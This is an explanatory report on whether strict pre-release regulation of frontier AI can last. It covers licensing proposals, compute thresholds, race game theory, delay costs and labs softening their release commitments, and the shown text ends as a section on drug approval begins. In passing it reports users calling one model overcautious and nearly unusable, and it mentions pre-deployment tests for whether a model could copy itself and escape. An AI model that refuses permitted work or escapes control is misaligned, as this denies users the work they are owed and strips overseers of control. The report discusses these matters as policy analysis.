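# Feasibility of strict pre-release regulation of frontier AI

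## What pre-release regulation is and what would make it feasible

Pre-release regulation of artificial intelligence requires developers to meet legal duties before releasing a model. Releasing a model means making it available to people outside the company that built it, through a product, a paid interface or published weights (the numbers a model acquires in training, which let anyone with enough computers run it). The debate is mostly about frontier models, which are general-purpose models about as capable as the best in existence at the time. Strict pre-release regulation bars the release of a frontier model until the model has passed a test specified in law or an authority has approved it, much as a drug company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator clears it.

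Congress has never passed a strict pre-release rule for AI, but the White House reviews new models before they come out, the European Union and China each impose their own duties tied to release, and several members of Congress want to go further. Even a wise strict rule might not last, because developers lose money while they wait to release a model and competitors abroad may not have to wait at all. How much this matters depends on the stage of a model's life at which the law applies and on how much power it gives reviewers.

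### From training to release

The developer first trains the model by running a vast number of calculations on specialised chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, noted that the most capable systems take months to train and use a large part of a company's computing power. The developer then trains the model further to make it useful and to teach it to refuse dangerous requests.

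The company then starts using the model internally, usually weeks or months before release, as Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) documented in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. OpenAI kept GPT-4 in-house for about six months. Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview running internally on February 24, 2026 and announced the model on April 7. Even then, it gave only a small set of cybersecurity partners access, because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. Delaney and colleagues think the in-house period has been getting shorter, but the evidence is thin. Their figure of three weeks for GPT-5 is the time that METR, an outside evaluator, had with the model, and OpenAI's own testing may have run longer.

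Safety testing overlaps with internal use. Staff, and sometimes outsiders, check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, and how easily a user could talk it out of its refusals. The developer then adds safeguards and tests again. These tests don't measure abilities the model gains after release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes how customers add abilities when they retrain a model on their own data, connect it to tools, or find better ways to prompt it. Users discovered, for instance, that telling a model to reason step by step made it markedly better at solving problems.

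The law could apply before training, before heavy internal use, at release, or later. Most rules so far apply at release, which Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace to product regulation and its assumption that risk begins when outsiders get the product. That assumption fits AI badly, because before release employees may run "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and may let the model change company code or launch training runs. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that some models may never be released. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view on the question in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, but the concern about internal use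 seems justified. A developer that may not yet sell a model can still use it, so a strict rule at release could lengthen the period in which nobody outside the company is monitoring it.

### The range of controls

The lightest control in use is the duty to publish a safety plan. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 and signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to publish a plan for how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. They may redact parts of the plan, but they must follow it. Delaney and colleagues note that the law sets no minimum standard for the plan, so a developer can comply by following a weak one. Outsiders can still read the published version and criticize it. The duty adds almost no delay before release, which partly explains why developers tolerate it.

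Notification goes a step further, because the government learns about a particular model. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, required developers to tell the government about very large training runs and to share the results of their safety tests, but it gave officials no power to stop a model's release.

Mandatory evaluation requires someone other than the developer to test the model, whether or not the tester can block release. Illinois has come closest among US states with S.B. 315, a 2026 law that makes third-party evaluation a binding obligation, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Legislators in California and New York included similar requirements in their bills but removed them before the final text. Voluntary review can look the same from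 outside, but a developer may legally decline it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, has voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release.

An approval regime, also called licensing, is at the strict end of pre-release regulation. It bars developers from releasing a model until an authority approves it. Belfield sketches one such regime as a "release gate". Independent bodies test the model, and the regulator uses the evidence to decide whether the model and its safeguards are acceptably safe. If they aren't, the regulator can delay release and demand more tests, more safeguards or further training. Anderljung and colleagues considered licensing development as well, since thieves can steal a model, and staff can use it, before release. As precedents,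 they noted that an experimental aircraft needs a special US certificate before it may fly, and that American laboratories holding certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and submit to inspection.

Moving from evaluation to approval is a bigger step than it looks, because delays at a licensing office also delay releases. If a tester has no power to block a release, a developer that has submitted its model as required can release it even if the testing is late.

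All of these controls require a way to identify which models they cover before anyone has measured what those models can do. The usual method is a compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the number of calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used in training. Compute is an attractive proxy for danger because, as Belfield explains, a developer knows the figure in advance but often learns of a capability only after training or even after release. A high threshold also exempts small companies. Executive Order 14110 and SB 53 both set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for the strictest duties ten times lower, at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

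Compute thresholds are becoming less reliable. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. About fifteen more lay between the two thresholds. Claude Mythos Preview, which alarmed Washington that spring, is not among the three, perhaps only because outsiders cannot estimate its training compute. A regulator who relied on public estimates would still have missed it. Better data and algorithms also let developers get more out of the same compute, as Anderljung and colleagues foresaw in 2023. The EU therefore lets its AI Office designate models that fall below its threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advised lawmakers to plan for replacing the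 metric as well as the number.

### Why act before release

The law ordinarily lets people sell products and deals with any harm afterwards. The case for treating frontier models differently starts from the size of the possible harm, since fining a company after an engineered epidemic would do little for the victims. Bommasani and colleagues write that powerful AI without safeguards could cause severe and in some cases irreversible harm, though they grant that experts disagree about how likely this is. The American state laws cover events that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

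Some releases are irreversible too. A developer that sells access to a dangerous model through its own servers can switch it off, but one that publishes the weights cannot, because other people hold copies. Weights can also spread further than the developer intended. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week, according to Anderljung and colleagues, users had posted them on several websites. With open-weight models, a regulator can act on the model itself only before publication.

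The remaining argument is about incentives. A developer collects the revenue from a release, while other people bear much of the harm if it goes wrong, so even a careful company will tend to take more risk than the public would choose. The standard remedy is liability. If victims can sue, the company will count their losses as its own. Liability is attractive because it doesn't delay releases or require an official to understand the model better than its makers do.

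However, liability works only up to the amount the company can pay. Suppose a release carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, an expected damage of $1 billion. A developer with $20 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $20 million, and releasing the model makes sense to its shareholders for any profit above $20 million. These numbers are invented, but the gap exists whenever the harm exceeds the developer's assets. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but insurers have limits too. The problem is mildest for the largest companies and worst for a small company that publishes weights. In either case, victims would first have to prove which model did the damage.

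Governments can also act after release without waiting for lawsuits, by fining a developer, naming it publicly or ordering its model off the market. They can also regulate how people use AI instead of the models themselves. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how the UK took this approach and set up a testing institute, but refrained from regulating frontier development. These methods suit harms that are frequent and limited, such as fraud or biased hiring software. They also let regulators learn from experience, which is a strong point for critics of strict pre-release rules. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that you have to deploy a model to a million people before you discover some of what it can do, a remark that Anderljung and colleagues quote. If he is right, no test before release will find everything, and a regulator who required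 certainty would never approve a model. There is still a narrower case for pre-release regulation, in which regulators test for the few capabilities that could do irreparable damage and leave the rest to be found in use.

### Where the licensing idea came from

At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on May 16, 2023, Senator Lindsey Graham contrasted lawsuits with licences. He said that people can sue the maker of a ladder that fails, but that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without first getting a licence from a commission. He asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, whether AI tools should need a licence too. Altman said his company had been calling for that.

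Asked for specifics later in the hearing, Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences, as Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* records. A model would have to pass specific tests before deployment, such as one for whether it could copy itself and escape, and independent auditors would check the results. The scheme was meant for models that might come as the field approached artificial general intelligence, not for those that existed at the time. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the industry, wanted a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's before any product reached a hundred million people. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to regulate particular uses and saw no need for a new agency.

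Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* gave the fullest early statement of the idea. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. They identified three difficulties: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a deployed model are hard to make reliable, and capabilities spread quickly through publication, imitation and theft. They reasoned that fines come too late for such problems, so governments should consider requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely. But they thought licensing made sense only for the highest-risk models, and that imposing it on the models of 2023 could have burdened developers out of proportion to the danger. They also warned that rules written too early might lock in a poor understanding of the technology, and that regulation can entrench the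 leading companies.

The industry's enthusiasm faded fast. Back before the Senate in May 2025, Altman asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", as reported by Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*

### Five conditions for a rule that lasts

The 2023 proposals were mainly about what a licence should require. Whether a government could keep such a rule in force depends on five conditions.

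1. **The delay is short compared with the pace of progress.** The cost of delay is what the developer, its customers and the public lose because a model comes out later. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Willison (2026) quoted in June 2026, argued that developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so that each week of waiting hurts. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. A four-month review would thus bring a model to market at about the time when anyone could download its equal. What counts is the time a review adds, however. A 30-day test that runs alongside six weeks of internal testing might add none.

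2. **The testers are able and numerous enough.** Anderljung and colleagues worried that a regulator short of expertise would come to depend on the companies for its judgments, and end up serving them. Too few testers can also mean a queue, and under an approval regime every developer in the queue is losing money. The shortage is not hypothetical: the EU's code of practice for these models lets a developer skip outside evaluation if it cannot find adequate experts, CSIS notes.

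3. **Rivals are covered too.** If one country's developers wait while another's don't, the dangerous capability arrives anyway and the developers who waited lose customers to the ones who didn't. Graham told Altman in 2023 that Congress would never quite get this right without doing something about China. Belfield was more hopeful, because only five to ten companies could afford frontier training and they all needed chips from a few suppliers, so governments could make access to chips depend on compliance. His hope rests on frontier models continuing to need enormous amounts of compute, as he says himself.

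4. **The rule has a sound legal basis.** A developer has to be able to find out whether the rule covers its model, what the model must pass, and how long the authority may take. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the White House's review as a de facto licensing system under a framework that the administration had not published, which left unclear even which models it covered. State laws have a different weakness. Congress can override them by preemption, the power of a federal law to displace state laws on the same matter, and a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge them in court.

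5. **Political support outlasts a change of government.** Developers plan training runs and data centres years ahead, and they have little reason to build their schedules around a rule they expect the next president to scrap. Popularity alone doesn't secure this. In polls that Anderljung and colleagues cite, 52 percent of Americans favoured pre-approval of certain AI systems in January 2022, and 70 percent did in a survey the following year. Executive Order 14110, which asked for much less than that, lasted until Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and rescinded it on his first day.

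## The race between developers to release first

Competition is the main reason developers object to delaying releases. In autumn 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three leading American developers, released top models so close together that one of Google's held first place for less than three weeks.

### Seven weeks of releases

Google was behind OpenAI before it released Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranks models on an Intelligence Index that combines several tests. Google had gone more than seven months without a new model above its cheaper Flash class, and its last one scored 30 on the index, against 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Argon also scored 53. Later releases kept changing the rankings.

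| Date (2026) | Model | Rank on the index, price and access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 30 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Level with GPT-6 Astra; half price, selected users only |
| October 28 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | First; half price, selected users only |
| By November 17 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | First |
| About November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Second |
| November 18 | Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | Third; list price 25 percent below Carbon's, open to the public |

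Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). OpenAI released its top models more slowly. TMTPost's *50天推出4款模型，谷歌想当“造物主”了？*, a Chinese account of the same weeks, puts 75 days between OpenAI's two latest top models, which dates GPT-6 Astra to early September.

Google made its comeback partly by charging low prices. At the launch discount, Argon cost $1.99 for each task on the index, against $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra. At full price it would have cost $3.98, more than Astra. Google also halved the price of Carbon, as Artificial Analysis noted in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). By the time of Neon, the pressure had reached programming, Anthropic's strongest market. Neon scored 59 on a separate index of coding agents, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored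 58. But Neon cost $6.86 per task, while Opus cost $12.61 and Fable $15.47.

None of these gains was secure. Carbon lost first place within 20 days. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that Neon replaced Argon in Google's Gemini app seven weeks after Argon's debut. OpenAI took second place with GPT-6.2 Astra, but users soon complained that it was overcautious and hard to direct. In one complaint that TMTPost collected, a user called it almost unusable.

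Customers are harder to trace than ranks, but Anthropic's revenue gives some idea of their movements. It reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45 percent from the previous quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called this poor growth by the company's standards. He attributed it to a period when users disliked several Opus models and were impressed by GPT-6 Astra, though he also mentioned problems with data retention on Fable and claims of a seasonal dip. His explanation is plausible, but he can't separate these causes. Growth of 45 percent a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year, so a developer can lose ground to a rival and still grow much faster than most companies.

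### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, during this race. US law requires such a filing to disclose risks, and Anthropic's list ran to 93 pages (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The company warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

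Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to investors as showing that its central business plan is to have AI do more and more of the work of building the next AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. He also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic told investors that it would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would slow its development only if the whole industry slowed down too. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down how much the company would give up for safety. That may be true, and a company selling shares has obvious reasons to sound like an ordinary business.

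Anthropic's shareholders have little power to punish the company for delaying a release. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. If even Anthropic won't slow down alone, the pressure to release quickly must come mostly from customers who can switch to a rival and from the cost of computing power.

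### A game with two developers

A simple game shows why two developers can both prefer waiting and still both release. Suppose each has finished a model and must decide whether to release it now or hold it for a safety review. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better. Developer A's result comes first in each pair.

| | B waits | B releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A waits** | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
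| **A releases** | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

If B waits, A gets 10 by releasing and 8 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 5 by releasing and 3 by waiting. So A does better by releasing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release and get 5 each, although each would have got 8 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites the exchange.

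A large enough penalty for early release makes waiting the better choice. If the expected penalty is *p*, a developer that releases while its rival waits gets 10 − *p*, compared with 8 for waiting. If the rival also releases, the developer gets 5 − *p*, compared with 3 for waiting. When *p* exceeds 2, each developer therefore does better by waiting whatever the other does, and both end up with 8. A law that imposes this penalty doesn't need to make anyone altruistic, and developers who would like to wait have reason to welcome it.

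Deterrence depends on the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. If the regulator wins half its cases, the fine must exceed 4. If it wins one in ten, the fine must exceed 20. Hiding a public release is nearly impossible, so most of the doubt would be about whether the law covered the model and whether the developer had misled the testers. Vague rules therefore provide weak deterrence even when the maximum fine is large.

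It also matters a great deal whom the law binds. Suppose it binds A but not B, which is abroad. B releases, and A obeys and gets 3, less than the 5 it would have had with no law. American developers make this complaint about competition from China, and within the game they are right.

Developers in this game can cooperate without a law if they play it repeatedly. Suppose they face the same choice with every generation of models, and each waits unless the other breaks ranks, after which neither ever waits again. A developer that breaks ranks gains 2 now but loses 3 in every later round, so it has no reason to do so if it values the next round at least 40 percent as much as the present one. Most companies would, since new models arrive every few weeks. But cooperation requires each developer to see what the others are doing, and it fails if one of them believes that the present round could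 settle the race for good.

### More teams and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known formal model of an AI race, assumes that whoever builds the first transformative AI wins everything. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

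A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

The simplest version has teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. Suppose they all choose the same *s*, and one team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. Against that, the team adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is 1/*n* of the time. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

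*s* × *e*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*e* × *n*)

If μ is at least *e* × *n*, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, they choose less safety as the number of teams grows. A team with many rivals will probably lose, so it has less to fear from its own recklessness.

The teams gain nothing from this recklessness because they all cut their precautions by the same amount. Each still wins with probability 1/*n*, as if they had all been careful. A rule that forced every team back to *s* = 1 would not reduce any team's chance of winning, but it would have to bind all of them.

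Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn more. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ = 2 and *e* = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

In one model of the race, a team that knows it is weak compensates by taking risks. When every team's capability is public, the strongest team takes only as much care as its lead over the second allows. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity between teams, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. Information about capability therefore makes the race more dangerous, a result that surprised the modellers.

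There are exceptions. When both enmity between teams and the importance of skill (μ) are low, public knowledge of the teams' capabilities can be safer than private knowledge. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that had no need to cut corners on safety.

The race model fits autumn 2026 only in part. Google lost first place in November and was selling a cheaper AI model soon afterwards, so the winner of each round clearly did not take everything. The race model would fit much better if AI that improves AI gave one developer a lead nobody could close, and Anthropic assumes something close to this in its own business plan.

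### Models in which waiting can hold

Newer work disputes the result about information. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that each advance their technology until they decide to stop for good. The further the leader goes, the more likely a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Past a certain point, each firm would rather stop if the other stops too. If each can immediately see when the other stops, neither goes beyond that point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, since only the rival's own advances could now raise the risk.

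This reasoning fails if firms can't see each other stop. A firm that stops while its rival continues unawares loses business and gets no extra safety. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain in the model. The same happens at any speed of news if each firm thinks the other is probably a fanatic who would never stop. At intermediate levels of trust, Fudenberg and Koh find that faster news initially makes things worse, because each firm prefers to wait for the other to stop and then follow. When news travels faster still, stopping early becomes attractive again.

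These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two models deal with different information about rivals. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how strong their rivals are and make one choice, while in *Racing to Ruin*, firms learn whether a rival has stopped, and they can respond. A regulator could therefore confirm that every developer is waiting its turn and keep the test scores confidential.

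The later paper *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops the assumption that stopping is final. It models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The danger depends on how far the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research. Both firms race when the danger is low, but when it is high, the leader holds back until safety catches up, purely to protect its own profits. At levels in between, either pattern may occur.

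The two-developer game can show how this middle case arises. Suppose a release by either firm creates a risk of disaster, with an expected loss of 3 for each firm whether one or both release. Waiting together is still worth 8 to each, but releasing alone is now worth 7 and leaves the other firm with 0, while releasing together is worth 2 to each. Each firm now does best by doing what it expects the other to do. The risk of disaster has removed the incentive to release first, but not the fear of being left behind. A penalty removes both because it falls only on a firm that releases.

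Secrecy inside the companies makes restraint harder here too. If a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until release, it can build a lead before its rival responds, and the longer they stay hidden, the more tempting this becomes. A pre-release review that held a model back for months without disclosing its capabilities would lengthen that delay, so developers would also have to report on their internal models.

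None of these papers establishes which case the real industry is in, because the models assume two firms with identical incentives and nobody has measured how much danger a given lead creates. There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in 2026, paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, better-paid unsafe development. Unsafe development carried a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Risk preferences alone did not explain the participants' unsafe choices, which also depended on habits formed early, what the opponent did and the fear of falling behind. The participants played for much smaller stakes than a company does, but their fear resembles the one the labs report.

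*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the payoffs assumed in the prisoner's dilemma. It denies that racing is the best choice whatever the other side does, arguing that advocates of racing exaggerate the prize, leave out the dangers and forget that racing provokes the opponent to race. Even if this objection is right about a race between governments, it may not apply to a commercial release, where the prize is next month's customers and the harm falls largely on other people.

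### What a delay costs

The speed of progress gives a rough measure of what a developer loses by waiting. METR, an outside evaluator, tracks the length of the software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. If a developer's product stays the same for *d* months while its rivals' products improve at this rate, the rivals' task length grows by a factor of 2<sup>*d*/3.6</sup> relative to the developer's.

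| Delay for one developer alone | Factor by which its product falls behind |
| --- | --- |
| Two weeks | 1.1 |
| 30 days | 1.2 |
| Three months | 1.8 |
| Six months | 3.2 |
| Ten months | 6.9 |

The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. If only one developer had to wait ten months for a review, which a drug company could consider quick, it would release a model at that level when its rivals' models handled about 185 hours of work, or more than four working weeks. Its product would already be obsolete.

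Even a one-month delay can determine whether a model ever reaches first place. If a review had delayed only Gemini 4 Carbon by 30 days, the model would have come out on November 27 instead of October 28. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both ranked above it by then, so Google would have missed its entire time in first place.

As a very rough estimate, a 30-day delay that moved Anthropic's whole growth curve back by 30 days would lower its revenue at any given date by about 11 percent, at the third quarter's rate of growth. That would be nearly $2 billion in a quarter like that one. The real loss would probably be smaller, because customers keep paying for older models during the wait and some growth comes from people finding new uses for them. A forced withdrawal could cost more, since it takes away a model that customers already rely on. Still, if a month's head start were worth anything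 like $2 billion, a developer could treat an expected penalty of a few million dollars as a fee.

These factors do not necessarily compound. If every model from a developer spends 30 days in review, the developer is always 30 days behind, so the gap stays at a factor of 1.2. It widens only if reviews get longer or if one model has to wait for the previous one to clear the queue. Too few testers can cause these delays, so the number of testers can matter more than the review period set by law.

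When the delay applies to every developer, most of the commercial harm to each one disappears. Every product comes out 30 days later, but customers have no better one to switch to, and the developers' ranking stays the same. The same reasoning applies to Dean Ball's point about training costs. If a developer earns back most of its outlay in the four months before rivals catch up, a 30-day delay for that developer alone removes a quarter of that period, whereas a delay for everyone moves the period later without shortening it.

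A shared delay of 30 days would still cost the industry money, because companies would collect the extra revenue from better models a month later while continuing to pay for data centres. Any developer outside the rule would gain a month on those it covers. The delay would also use up about a quarter of the four-month lead over open-weight models.

### Work that continues behind the delay

The delay sets a company back less than the table suggests, because staff can keep using the model for research during the review. Its product falls behind, but its research may not, and when the review ends the company might skip the old model and submit a better one.

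This internal work has become valuable. METR spent months studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the speedup. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

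If METR is right, a release rule on its own could leave the developer improving its models at twice the old speed while the public sees the results later. Anthropic wrote in a roadmap dated October 19 that policies to stop dangerous releases may need a companion measure on the pace of research. Its deadline for proposing one is January 15, 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

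But a long enough delay would also slow the laboratory's internal work, because sales pay for computing power and users find faults that staff miss. A delay of thirty days probably wouldn't slow a company that Mowshowitz estimates has $131 billion on hand.

### What users lose

The calculation so far leaves out users. A delay shared by every developer keeps companies from losing ground to each other, but users still go without better answers and, often, lower prices. A business that runs 100,000 coding tasks a month on Claude Opus 5.5, and could run them equally well on Gemini 4 Neon, would pay about $575,000 extra for each month Neon was delayed.

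Delay could cause much larger losses in medicine and science. Amodei, who trained as a biologist, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he entered AI because he thought it would become the best way to speed up biomedical work. If a model does make treatments available sooner, delaying its release by a month will harm some patients, and that harm won't appear in any developer's accounts.

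How much users lose from a delayed release depends on the model. GPT-6.2 Astra's unhappy users might have preferred to wait for a better version. Neon scored only one point higher than Carbon on the index, so delaying it would mainly have denied users its lower price. Developers can reduce the loss by giving early access to the people who need the model most. Google gave Argon first to a small group of cybersecurity partners, as Mills (2026) reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*. A law that counted such access as a full release would make careful launches harder, so an exemption for small, trusted groups would be sensible.

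### Promises that depended on rivals

The labs set conditions for their own releases before any law required it. These promises are a fair test of whether labs can restrain themselves under competition, because each lab could choose rules it expected to keep.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs. The new version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

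There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's clause, because once anyone can get a dangerous capability from one company, withholding it at another prevents less harm. But OpenAI judges for itself whether the conditions are met. If several developers adopt similar clauses, the least careful one leads the others to lower their safeguards, each staying slightly safer than the company below it. Armstrong and colleagues described the same process, in which teams reduce their precautions a little at a time in response to one another.

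Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put the necessary protections in place, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The third version dropped that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer. Anthropic called this a collective action problem in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), arguing that if careful developers paused while others went on, the ones with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research.

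Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. The US government had shifted its focus from safety towards competitiveness. No single company could provide some of the protections that future models would need, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report judged "currently not possible". The tests had also been less decisive than Anthropic had hoped. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

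A government would face that last difficulty too, because a law can't make an ambiguous result clear. A regulator would have to decide whether to favor release or delay when the evidence is unclear, and to do so quickly, because task lengths are doubling every 3.6 months.

Mowshowitz, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments and barriers to releasing models". He thought the company would now release whatever it could justify with arguments it found reasonable. He credited it for saying so openly instead of quietly breaking the promise just before a launch. His criticism has some force, because Anthropic conceded in the new policy that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which careless developers overtake a careful one that pauses. The company had also met its existing safeguards at reasonable cost,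 and it abandoned the promise because it expected a harder choice later.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's policy in 2023, and Anthropic says that its principles later informed laws in California, New York and Europe. Anthropic now has to publish risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. Competition spread the easier parts of the policy to other companies, but the commitment to pause, which was harder to keep, lasted less than two and a half years.

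Anthropic's remaining commitment to pause is conditional. It will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only until it stops believing that its lead is significant. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, until its own protections match theirs. The July 2026 version of the policy still included an appendix on competitors. These conditions may matter soon, because Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already met it.

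In the game's terms, Anthropic has promised to wait when its rival can't release or is being equally careful. The autumn's rankings rule out the first, easier case, because no developer's lead lasted. To recognize the second, Anthropic would need to know how well competitors protect their models, and it admits that it often won't have enough information to tell. It wants third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and judge their safety arguments.

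Amodei publicly took up the same idea in September 2026, calling for slower frontier development so that safety work could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to back an international effort. Critics answered that government intervention could mainly protect the established companies and their profits. They have a point, because a shared delay does the leaders little harm, while a fixed testing cost is hardest on a newcomer. Exempting small developers would answer part of the objection, but any exempt company that reached the frontier would be free to release first.

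## Drug approval in the United States

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. People who want strict rules for frontier AI cite this system more than any other. Gary Marcus did so at a 2023 Senate hearing, and the White House later considered drug-style vetting of AI models before abandoning the idea. Drug companies wait years for permission and still invest heavily, so strict approval can coexist with a profitable industry. But drugs differ from AI models in ways that make the wait easier for companies to tolerate.

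### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

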